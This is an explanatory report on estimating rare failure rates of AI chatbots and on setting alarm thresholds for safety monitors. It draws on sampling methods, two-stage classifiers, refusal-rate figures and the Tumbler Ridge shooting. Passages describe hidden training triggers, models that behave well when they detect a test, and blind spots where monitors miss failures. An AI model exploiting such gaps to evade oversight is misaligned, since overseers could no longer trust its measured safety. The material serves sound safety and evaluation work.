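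The longest extrapolations were to about a thousand times as many prompts as were tested. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion would have to extrapolate to a million times as many. Anthropic drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so these results don't show how accurate the forecasts are when users change.

### Why forecasts err high or low

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a 2026 analysis of Anthropic's method, finds that its forecasts usually err on the high side, which is the safer direction. They can be too low when the test set lacks a rare type of prompt on which the model often fails. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give a fuller version of the analysis, which splits the error into three main parts:

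forecast − true highest score ≈ noise + curvature − missing types

The noise term tends to be positive because of how the method assigns rarities to the highest test scores. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 score, but the average rarity of that score on a logarithmic scale is about one in 1,780. The line therefore overstates how fast scores rise. Other ways of assigning rarities can remove this bias, but not the random error around it.

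The curvature term is positive if high scores are rarer than a straight line implies, and negative if they are more common.

The missing-types term can be far larger than the other two. Suppose one risky conversation in 5,000 is in a language in which the model encourages suicide half the time. A test set of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none of these conversations. If it contains none, the developer would get the forecasts in the table above, with a highest elicitation probability of 2.1% after 100 days. But by then about 20 of these conversations would actually have taken place, each with an elicitation probability of 50%, and the model would have failed in about 10 of them.

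Real prompts seem to make forecasts too low. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Their forecast of the highest probability in a larger set of prompts was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 and got a forecast about 60 times too low. Anthropic's forecasts were usually too high, probably because one model had written all the prompts about a given substance, which made them more alike than prompts from thousands of different people.

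A forecaster cannot predict scores for an unseen type of prompt if the familiar types carry no information about those scores. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose retraining the model being tested so that the forecast becomes accurate. They tested this mainly on a game in which the model must keep a password secret. Their first attempt greatly improved the forecast, but partly by making the model less safe. The highest probability of revealing the password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. After they blocked changes that would directly raise a prompt's risk, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60 and leaks became much rarer.

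This has worked on models with up to 8 billion parameters, but it needs examples of the rare types during training. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that training against a risk score can make that score a worse measure of danger, since a model might learn to leak the password later in its reply, in a part the score doesn't cover.

### Reaching rare failures in stages

Research on these small probabilities in language models goes back to Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They named the problem low probability estimation and studied only rare inputs. Their models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most likely next token. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make the model choose a particular token, for tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model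 about 65,000 times, and Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running it 4.3 billion times.

One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce a given token and corrects the estimate for the search's bias toward them. The other, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often it would reach a state that produces the token. One version of activation extrapolation splits each record into two parts and recombines parts from different records, which turns 65,000 records into about 4 billion artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts are independent.

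Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. But Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. If a failure depends on an input that nobody can find, the estimate from importance sampling will probably be zero.

Several methods from 2026 approach the failure in stages. They score how close each case is to failing, keep the closest tenth, create new variations of those, and repeat. A one-in-a-million failure then becomes six steps that each have a probability of 1 in 10:

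P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(failure, given the last stage)

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SCARCE* that, for a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000, sampling in stages takes about 100,000 samples, whereas random sampling would need 10 million for a 10% error. The staged method needs fewer samples only if the cases it scores as close to failing are more likely than others to lead to a failure.

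Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply the stages to a model's internal activity instead of its text. They fit a distribution to the activity that ordinary inputs produce, then move step by step toward states that would produce the rare token. On small models like Wu and Hilton's, this was more accurate than the recombination method when the model had one or four layers, and about as accurate when it had two. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the recombination method could score better, because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer concerned about catastrophe might prefer errors in that direction. The accuracy of the staged estimate also depends on the fitted distribution, which may include internal states that no real input would produce.

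Parulekar and Liu also point out a weakness in the earlier comparison. Wu and Hilton's error measure could not handle estimates of exactly zero, which their methods often returned, so they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true answers. A developer who doesn't know the true failure rate cannot make this adjustment.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare replies by generating many replies in parallel with the unaltered model and pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method groups similar partial replies, copies those in underrepresented groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial replies look dangerous, and each has a weight of 1/1,000. Replacing each of the 10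 with 50 copies gives 500 dangerous partial replies, each with a weight of 1/50,000. If 5 of these end in failure, and no others do, the estimated failure probability is 5/50,000, or 1 in 10,000.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how badly the method groups the replies, but bad grouping makes it noisy. Liu and colleagues had a small story-writing model continue a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. With the best grouping, which used the model's internal activity, their method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. With random grouping, it needed more than five times as many.

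Even the best version was unreliable in a single run, since its estimates varied between runs by more than the probability being estimated. Estimates from the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues varied more between runs than estimates from direct sampling would have on the same budget, so the method's 10- to 20-fold saving does not carry over to every task. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the new method's average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for importance sampling. But these failures were not rare, occurring 0.25% to 3.8% of the time.

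A more practical advantage is that developers can reuse their samples after changing the definition of failure. Liu and colleagues did this with broader definitions of a toxic story. Under the broadest definition, their estimates were off by 1% to 14%. The importance sampling estimate was 58% too low because the altered model had concentrated on the original kind of failure.

Pernice and Aranguri report the largest reduction in rollouts in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a 2026 forum post. They mix a model with a less safe version of it in varying proportions, measure the failure rate in mixtures that fail often, and extrapolate to the original model. The logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original's share grows. For example, if the failure rate is 10% when the original's share is 50% and 1% when it is 70%, the line gives about 0.03%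 for the original model.

The 30-fold figure is for ranking prompts, not estimating their failure rates. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row and tested whether the method could identify those the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. The method separated the two groups as well as direct sampling did with 30 times as many replies, and better than importance sampling did. But it would have ranked the prompts equally well if every estimate had been ten times too high. They also caution that the straight line is an empirical observation about these two models and may not hold elsewhere.

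*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) borrows a technique from physics. The method repeatedly cuts a reply at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and favors rewrites that move toward the rare property. Combining runs that favor these rewrites more and less strongly recovers the original probabilities. The paper demonstrates this on children's stories that are unusually hard to read, which avoids the need for safety expertise, but the method's accuracy for harmful replies is unknown.

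Two other methods deal with rare prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from random numbers and move in stages toward those that cause excessively long or repetitive replies. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, and the method works on commercial models whose internals are secret. But the estimates vary with how they generate the prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use. Wang and colleagues estimate how often jailbreaks succeed in a population of users, given the share who are attackers. Their average error was 2.6%, but the reference rates used to measure it were uncertain by about 28%. The method also needs labeled examples of successful jailbreaks, so it can't estimate the rate of a kind of failure nobody has seen.

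| Source | Access needed | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights | Harmful requests, flattery and made-up facts |
| Parulekar and Liu | Internal activity | Single tokens in models with up to four layers |
| Liu and colleagues | Internal activity and partial replies | Toxic stories and harmful requests |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Next-token probabilities of the model and a less safe version | Harmful requests to one small model |
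| Dorman and colleagues | Partial replies that the model can continue | Readability and likelihood of children's stories |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts and replies only | Overlong replies from 12 models, two of them commercial |
| Wang and colleagues | Internal activity of a separate safety classifier, with labeled jailbreaks | Jailbreaks in a simulated population of users |

Developers have all of this access to their own models, so the greater obstacle for them is that these methods have not been checked enough. The methods confirmed at the lowest probabilities estimate how often tiny models output a single token. Those tested on harmful replies from larger models have been checked only down to probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

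### Failures that don't belong to the tail

All these methods assume that unseen failures resemble the worst cases testers have seen or can provoke. Anthropic compares its forecasts to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. That works if the water cools steadily, but would miss a hot spring on the lake bed.

The assumption is plausible for a model that is slightly too agreeable with people in despair. Mildly bad replies would be fairly common, worse ones less so, and open encouragement of suicide would be the most extreme result of the same tendency. It is much less plausible for a model with a hidden trigger, such as a phrase planted during training, because the model may behave perfectly until the phrase appears. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a likely test could also show no warning signs.

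Jailbreaks discovered after release violate the assumption in another way, because their frequency can rise suddenly. If 1,000 users of the assistant in the running example each tried a new jailbreak once in the same week, and it worked half the time, they would cause 500 failures instead of the usual 70. Extrapolation is also poorly suited to help with weapons of mass destruction. A model that lacks the necessary knowledge can't help, whatever the prompt, so its results can't be used to predict what a more capable successor would do.

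Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a trigger occurs in a share ε of test prompts and a share δ of real ones, and raises the probability of harm by L. For any method of estimating the risk from m random test prompts, there is some model for which the average error is at least

(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

A safe model and a dangerous one give identical replies until the trigger appears. If the trigger occurs in one test prompt in 10 million but in 1% of real prompts, and always causes harm, a failure rate estimated from a million test prompts can be off by at least 0.23 percentage points on average. That error is more than 2,000 times the overall failure rate in the running example.

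This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show that real models have such triggers. But no analysis of the same replies could tell the two models apart, so better statistics alone can't solve the problem. Srivastava also gives a guarantee for testers who can detect the trigger inside the model and have samples from real use. Even with a perfect detector, that guarantee requires about a million samples to estimate the risk to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, and about 100 trillion for one in a million.

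Ordinary changes of wording can make a harmful answer far more likely, even without a trigger. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading hostility toward foreigners, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million. For the most dangerous rewording, it was 19%. If users used the 25 rewordings equally often, the average probability would be at least 0.76%, or about 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

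A very precise estimate of the failure rate for one prompt can therefore be almost useless for estimating the rate across all traffic. A better sampling method reduces uncertainty only about that prompt, so a developer still has to measure many different conversations.

Angell and colleagues also tested whether they could forecast the worst result on some prompts from measurements on others. They used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the worst result among the rest, and the forecasts were accurate. But they divided the rewordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both parts, and the test was of new wordings of familiar requests. For a harder test, a developer can leave out every conversation in one language or about one kind of danger, forecast the worst result among them from the remaining conversations, and compare the forecast with the actual result.

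## Setting the alarm threshold for live monitoring

A live monitor can help a user whose conversation is going wrong now, which an estimate of the failure rate can't do. When the monitor's score for a conversation passes a threshold, the developer's software or staff respond. The threshold determines how many real cases they act on and how many harmless users they disturb.

### From a score to an action

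The mildest action is to save the conversation for later study, which the user won't notice. The software can also make the next reply more cautious, hand the request to a weaker model, block the reply or end the chat. Other actions need a human reviewer, who can read the conversation and then suspend the account, alert a parent or call the police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that, to guard against violence, automated systems flag accounts and conversations, and trained staff read them in context. The reviewers can dismiss a case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

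Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarizes milder steps that OpenAI announced in October 2026. ChatGPT will be more careful with information that someone could misuse if recent chats show warning signs of violence. It will also be able to end a chat if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings.

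To respect users' privacy, OpenAI does not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Instead, ChatGPT directs users to local crisis services, and OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's.

Each action needs its own threshold because the harm from a false alarm depends on the action. An unnecessary hotline number is a minor annoyance, while an unnecessary police visit can frighten a whole family. The time available to check an alarm also differs. Software has to decide within seconds whether to block a reply, which is too fast for human review, but a reviewer can read a conversation before anyone calls the police.

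A monitor's score can also differ widely from the probability that a conversation is a real case. Of the conversations it scores at 0.9 out of 1, only one in 50 may be real. To find the probability, the developer has to review a random sample of real conversations at each score level and record the share that are real cases. This takes a lot of reading at the lower levels. Even if 3,000 reviewed conversations with similar scores contain no real case, the probability could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three.

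### When to act

Suppose a conversation has a probability p of being a real case. If the developer acts, there is a probability of 1 − p that the conversation was harmless and the action does damage F. If the developer does nothing, there is a probability p of missing a real case, at a cost M. Acting has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × F < p × M

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > F / (F + M)

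The developer should act when the probability that a case is real exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. The threshold is 50% if the two are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

M is the harm that the action would have prevented, minus any damage the action does in a real case, rather than the whole harm of the event. If an attack would cause harm of 1,000 and a police visit has a one in five chance of stopping it, M is at most 200. If the action doesn't help at all, M is zero and no probability short of certainty could justify taking it.

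The table gives thresholds for some invented costs, where 1 is the cost of one needlessly cautious reply.

| Action | Cost of acting on a harmless case | Cost of not acting on a real case | Act above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save for later study | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Give a more cautious reply | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Send to a human reviewer | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| End the chat | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
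| Call the police | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |

The rule applies to each case separately, not to a monitor's alarms as a group. If 8% of alarms are real, the most suspicious ones may be real half the time and the least suspicious only 0.5% of the time. A developer who checks only that overall precision exceeds 1% will send reviewers many conversations that aren't worth reading.

Health economists have calculated such thresholds for suicide prevention. Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, in *Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients*, compared two interventions for patients flagged by a statistical model. Regular contact and follow-up cost $96 a year and reduced the risk of a suicide attempt by 17%, while cognitive behavioral therapy cost $1,088 and reduced it by 53%. An intervention counted as worthwhile if it cost at most $150,000 per year of healthy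 life gained. By that standard, follow-up was worthwhile if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide, and therapy if at least 1.7% would. A model with a precision of 1% could therefore justify follow-up but not therapy.

### Why people disagree about the costs

Ross and colleagues could use published figures for the cost of treatment and its effect. Nobody has such figures for most of the actions in the table. For example, nobody knows how often ending a chat or calling the police prevents a death.

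False alarms and missed attacks also harm different people. A user whose harmless question goes unanswered can complain or leave for a competitor, so the developer notices. The victim of a missed attack may never have used the product. A developer that considers only its own losses could therefore set a very different threshold from one that counts everyone's. It isn't obvious which threshold would be stricter, since a lawsuit or scandal after a missed attack may hurt the developer more than thousands of annoyed users would.

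Each additional false alarm can do more harm than the last. Each takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and by the thousandth in a day, a real case may have to wait until the next day. If users expect to be reported for mentioning suicide or anger, some will stop mentioning them, and the monitor will no longer receive messages that could reveal real cases.

The rule gives extreme results for catastrophes. If helping someone build a biological weapon is a million times as bad as wrongly blocking a question, the developer should block any request with more than a one in a million chance of being part of a real attempt to build one, which could include much of ordinary biology. Blocking that much may be right for a while, but the decision then depends almost entirely on a ratio that nobody can measure. The rule also treats blocked questions as trivial, when some may come from people developing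 medicines.

### A monitor with two stages

A developer can get fewer false alarms for the same number of misses by checking conversations in two stages. Suppose the assistant in the running example has a first stage that uses little compute and reads all 10 million conversations a day. It catches 95% of failures and flags 1% of harmless conversations. A slower, more accurate second stage reads only the flagged conversations. Of those, it catches 95% of the failures and wrongly confirms 0.1% of the harmless conversations.

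| Conversations | Failures | Harmless | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All traffic in a day | 10 | 10 million | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 9.5 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by both stages | 9 | 100 | 8% |

By the invented costs above, a precision of 8% is high enough for human review but too low for the police. At ten minutes each, reading 109 alarms would take about 18 hours a day, which two or three reviewers could manage. The price is about one missed failure a day, half of it from each stage. (In practice the developer would have to estimate the number of misses, because nobody sees them.)

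Only about one in 10,500 first-stage alarms is real, so they would be useless to people. But each one only triggers a second automated check. If that check costs a cent, it is worthwhile as long as catching a failure is worth more than about $105. Staging also saves computing. If the second stage uses 50 times as much computing per conversation as the first, running it on 1% of traffic adds only 50% to the computing used by the first stage.

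Anthropic uses this design to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage that reads the model's internal activity while it writes. This takes almost no extra computing because the model has already produced that activity. In a month of real traffic, the first stage passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also notes that a first stage can raise more false alarms without frustrating users if it escalates exchanges instead of refusing them.

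### When both stages make the same mistakes

The calculation depends on the second stage having a false positive rate of 0.1% on the conversations the first stage flagged. These are the difficult ones, such as crime fiction, questions about overdoses and jokes about murder. If the developer measured the 0.1% on ordinary traffic, the rate on these conversations could be much higher.

If the two stages' mistakes on harmless conversations have a correlation of only 0.1, both stages will wrongly flag about 3,200 harmless conversations a day instead of 100, by the formula for two graders that share mistakes. Precision will fall from 8% to 0.3%. At worst, the first stage flags every harmless conversation that the second stage would wrongly confirm. Reviewers would then get 10,000 false alarms a day, as many as if the second stage had read all the traffic by itself, and fewer than one alarm in 1,000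 would be real.

Shared misses do less harm here. The monitor raises an alarm only when both stages flag a problem, so a failure that the first stage misses is lost whether or not the second would have caught it. If both stages miss exactly the same failures, the monitor catches slightly more, 9.5 a day instead of 9. Shared misses do matter if the developer runs a second monitor on all traffic to catch what the first one misses.

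The developer should measure the second stage's errors on conversations that the first stage flagged, and give the two stages different kinds of information. Cunningham and colleagues found that two classifiers' scores were less correlated when one read the model's internal activity and the other read the text than when both read the text. But they measured this on deliberate attempts at misuse, so it is weaker evidence about shared false alarms in ordinary conversations.

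Another way to gather evidence is to wait for more alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for computer networks, where acting on every alarm costs too much and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. A chatbot developer could similarly wait for repeated alarms about one user. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and each week a monitor flags 95% of such users and 1% of the others. If the weekly results are independent, the probability that a flagged user is planning an attack is about 0.01% after one week, 0.9% after two weeks in a row and 46% after three. But a crime novelist may set off the monitor every week, in which case the repeated alarms add little evidence. Waiting for three alarms also gives a real attacker two more weeks to act.

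### Low precision in other fields

Computer security researchers identified this problem decades ago. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that false alarms limit an intrusion detector's usefulness more than misses do. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2012) give an example with a million log records a day, one or two intrusions that each leave traces in ten records, and a single security officer. With two intrusions, 20 of the million records are real evidence. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the officer has to find those 20 among about 1,000 false alarms.

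Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate would have to be around 1 in 100,000, and that this might be unattainable. At that rate, the detector would raise ten false alarms a day, and two-thirds of all alarms would be real. The two-stage monitor in the running example has the same false positive rate, but only 8% of its alarms are real because the failures it looks for are 20 times rarer than Axelsson's intrusion records.

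*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) found a similar problem in suicide prediction. It reviewed 64 models from five countries, covering more than 14 million people. Most models had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but in most of them, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so. The review concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

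Ross and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion, though they didn't dispute that precision was low. By their calculation, follow-up contact is worthwhile if at least 0.07% of the flagged patients would otherwise die by suicide, and therapy is worthwhile if at least 0.2% would. A model with a precision of 0.5% would exceed both thresholds. Their argument seems the better one for cheap and harmless actions. It doesn't apply to actions that can hurt the person flagged, such as forced hospitalization or a visit from armed police.

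Even when the response to an alarm is inexpensive, preventing one death can involve thousands of false alarms. Ross and colleagues used the example of a model that catches 25% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Flagging patients once a year and offering them follow-up would prevent 0.5 deaths per 100,000 people, with about 10,000 false alarms per death prevented. With therapy, there would be about 3,100 false alarms per death prevented.

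Cancer screening does better, but its false alarms still far outnumber the lives it saves. In the US National Lung Screening Trial, which reported its main results in 2011, about 26,700 heavy smokers and former smokers had up to three yearly CT scans. The scans produced about 17,500 false alarms, and the group had 87 fewer deaths from lung cancer than a group of the same size that had chest X-rays, or about 200 false alarms per death averted. Most people with false alarms needed only further scans, but some had invasive procedures, so the burden of a false alarm varied widely even within one program.

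### Reviewers who rarely see a real case

People who check alarms also make more mistakes when real cases are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Experts have the same problem. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe gave breast cancer specialists the same X-rays in two settings. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers during normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% in a set where it was common.

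The effect can be much stronger for the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Another advantage of staging is that reviewers would see a real case most hours, since about 8% of the two-stage monitor's alarms are real. But particular kinds of failure would still be very rare. A reviewer who sees daily cases of the AI encouraging suicide may not be looking for one where it helps a user poison someone, which might come up once a year.

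Some of these misses seem easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many misses are hasty responses. Letting reviewers correct their decisions, or slowing them down, may therefore help. However, the experiment tested ordinary people in a laboratory, and correcting a hasty click is easier than noticing a subtle warning sign in a long conversation. Developers can also mix past failures into the reviewers' queue so that failures are less rare, but reviewers may then become too quick to report them.

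### How often safety classifiers block real users

Anthropic has published unusually specific figures on its classifiers for dangerous weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with Claude, or about 19 extra refusals. The increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement. In the running example, the same increase would mean 38,000 more refusals a day.

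The 2026 version ran in the background on queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, flagging 0.05% of them without refusing any. Anthropic's announcement calls this figure the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries flagged. Some of the flagged queries may have been dangerous, so the false positive rate is probably a little lower.

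The final design refused 0.05% of real traffic, only about a third less than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for a newer build of the older design. Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop because it compares the final rate with an earlier one of 0.38%. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, 0.038% and 0.036%. The final design's clearer advantage is that it needed less than a twentieth of the extra computing that the older one did.

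At 10 million queries a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals. If ten of them were correct, the precision would be 0.2%. Under the threshold rule, the average refusal would then be justified if missing a real case were at least 500 times as bad as refusing a harmless query, which is surely true when the case is a request for help with a weapon that could kill thousands.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards covering several subjects, including cybersecurity. It reported at launch that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That could be up to 100 times the earlier rate, though a session can contain many queries. When the safeguards trigger, a less capable model answers instead, so a false alarm inconveniences the user less than a refusal would.

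Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at first because misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. The classifier blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless, as the threshold rule recommends when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and biology queries went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from more accurate classification and how much from a higher threshold.

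### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to the Canadian government.

An automated system had flagged the account for human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, its threshold for a referral. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) reports that the staff disagreed, and that some urged the company to alert Canadian police.

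The monitor raised an alarm about eight months before the attack, and reviewers banned the user. The information stayed inside the company only because the case did not meet its threshold for calling the police. The ban achieved little because the shooter had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public. A ban can even make a dangerous user harder to track, because the new account has no history of alarms.

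O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria in the months before the letter. The criteria now cover users who pose an imminent risk but never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. The company also promised to reassess the thresholds of its automated systems periodically.

In September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in California. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that the claims are untested and that no court has applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without the chats, the public can't judge how strong the warning signs were.

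### Whether to call the police sooner

Giansante argues that AI companies should have a legal duty to report. Banks must report transactions that suggest money laundering, and health professionals must report patients who pose a serious threat, because silence can be catastrophic. AI companies set their own thresholds and face no penalty for getting them wrong, which Giansante thinks gives them a reason to do nothing.

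In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist accepts that a report would have been better in this case but opposes a lower threshold. Geist argues that lowering it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, that innocent people could face police investigations "or worse", and expects the same standard to spread to emails, text messages and stored documents. Geist would instead require companies to publish their criteria and the number of reports they make. If the criteria then look too strict, the government could set uniform ones.

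Giansante and Geist would both take the standard out of the company's private control. They differ mainly over the harm of a false alarm, which Giansante hardly discusses and Geist treats as central. The comparison with banks doesn't settle this disagreement, because a needless report about a bank transfer is less intrusive than one about a private conversation.

The shooting can't show where the threshold should be. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers had seen 1,000 accounts that looked equally alarming, and only this user went on to kill. The probability of an attack would have been 0.1% for each account. If they had seen only four such accounts, it would have been 25%. The public doesn't know how many such accounts there were, so it can't tell which situation OpenAI was in.

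If one report in ten about a real attacker would prevent the attack, someone who would accept 10,000 needless police visits to prevent one mass shooting should report anyone whose probability of being an attacker is above about 0.1%. Someone who would accept only 100 needless visits should wait until the probability is about 9%.

*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement from July to September 2026, roughly one for every 5 million of its more than a billion weekly users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation in the first half of the year, about 300 times as many per quarter. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, and recognizing an illegal image is far easier than predicting a crime.

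OpenAI says that its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The number of referrals alone isn't enough to calculate their precision. For 200 referred users, precision would be 75% if 150 were planning violence, but 1% if only 2 were. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report in early 2027, but it has not committed to including outcomes.

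Outcomes would help, but they are hard to interpret. When police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one or there may have been nothing to prevent. An arrest doesn't prove there was a real threat either. Rijo reports that one of the two cases OpenAI linked to as examples involved a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

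## Finding what the monitor misses

People who review only a monitor's alarms learn how many are real, but not how many failures the monitor missed. In the running example, the two-stage monitor raises 109 alarms a day, 9 of them real. A system could produce those same alarms and be much more or less dangerous, depending on how many failures go undetected.

| Failures missed per day | Failures in total | Precision | Sensitivity |
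| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 8% | 90% |
| 9 | 18 | 8% | 50% |
| 91 | 100 | 8% | 9% |

The reviewers would read the same 109 conversations in every row. A monitor that raises no alarms is even harder to interpret, since the model may be safe or the monitor may not be working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's latest risk assessment, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap it had not noticed earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* apparently describes the same gap. A lack of alarms would not by itself have revealed it, because a working filter also raises none if nobody asks about weapons.

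### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to people whose screening test was positive. *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification is Subject to Selection Bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) shows how to correct for it. Suppose 1,000 people take a screening test, and doctors biopsy everyone with a positive result but only a tenth of the others.

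| Screening result | People | Biopsied | Found to be ill | Estimated ill in the whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Negative | 900 | 90 | 4 | 40 |

Among the people who had biopsies, the screening test caught 80 of the 84 who were ill, a sensitivity of 95%. But the 4 missed cases represent about 40 missed cases, so the true sensitivity is closer to 80 out of 120, or 67%. The same correction lowers the false positive rate from 19% to about 2%.

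For a monitor, the corrected formula is

sensitivity = real cases among flagged conversations / (real cases among flagged conversations + estimated real cases among unflagged ones)

The correction assumes that people with negative results who had biopsies resemble those who didn't, at least after adjusting for recorded differences. If doctors chose the people with the most worrying symptoms for biopsy, the estimate of 40 is too high. A developer can avoid this problem by reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations.

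### Reviewing what the monitor passed

Random review doesn't require guessing what the missed failures look like, but as with any low-risk traffic, failures are so rare that the sample must be very large. Even to show that the monitor in the example catches at least half of all failures, the developer would have to rule out more than 9 misses a day, which means reviewing about 3.3 million unflagged conversations without finding a failure.

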